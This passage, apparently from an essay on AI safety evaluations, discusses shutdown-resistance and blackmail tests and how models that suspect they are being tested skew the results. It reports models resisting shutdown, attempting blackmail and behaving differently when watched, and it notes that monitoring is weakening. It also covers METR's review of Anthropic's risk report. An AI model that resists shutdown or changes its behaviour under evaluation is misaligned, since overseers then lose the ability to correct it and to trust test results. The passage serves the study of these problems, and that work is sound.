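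The results may also have different causes. Unfinished work is a good explanation for the maths test but a poor one for the partner test. Familiarity with similar stories explains the blackmail well, but a list of easy sums with a shutdown notice doesn't much resemble a familiar story. Researchers could learn more by testing the same model in four situations: with and without an unfinished task, each with dramatic and dull wording. If the task mattered only when the wording was dramatic, for example, that would be evidence that the two causes work together.

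### When models suspect a test

All these experiments assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. AISI's findings from December 2026 make this harder to believe. When AISI tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model resists shutdown in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of the researchers' runs, they will see resistance in about 1.8% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its real jobs, it will resist in about 18% of those. The researchers' figure would be too low by a factor of ten.

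Researchers could look only at runs in which the model didn't suspect a test, but 1,000 runs would include just 40 of these, and those 40 might be unusual in other ways. Researchers can also usually detect suspicion only if the model writes it down. AISI warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so the absence of written suspicion may become less informative.

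Suspecting a test can also make a model resist more. Gemini often treated the shutdown notice as a puzzle to solve, so it may have resisted more than it would have in a real office. We therefore can't correct for suspicion by assuming that models behave worse outside tests. Summerfield and colleagues add that researchers sometimes exaggerate what models know about tests. A model may be able to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations without recognising that it is being tested itself.

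Apparent progress is uncertain for the same reason. When AISI replayed the incident with newer Claude models, they attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The two explanations could be hard to separate even in principle, because training that makes a model more careful may also make it more likely to notice artificial situations.

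Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. This is an especially serious problem for shutdown tests. Researchers can't easily make them realistic without giving a model real power to prevent its shutdown, and a model familiar with the literature will recognise a plan to switch it off as a standard test scenario.

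### Why the risk is low for now

If tests can't establish that models are willing to accept control, people have to rely partly on what models can do. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at the AI evaluation organisation METR, reached this conclusion about Anthropic's models in October 2026. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* considered Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

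Anthropic's own argument similarly begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model might be willing to resist its overseers but unable to do so for long without someone noticing. Limited capability could therefore keep serious resistance rare even in models inclined to it, much as weakness keeps a subordinate animal from challenging a dominant one. Because models are quickly becoming more capable, a judgement based on their limits needs frequent revision.

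Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They had no access to the models for this review and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. Some examples that Anthropic left out of its public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
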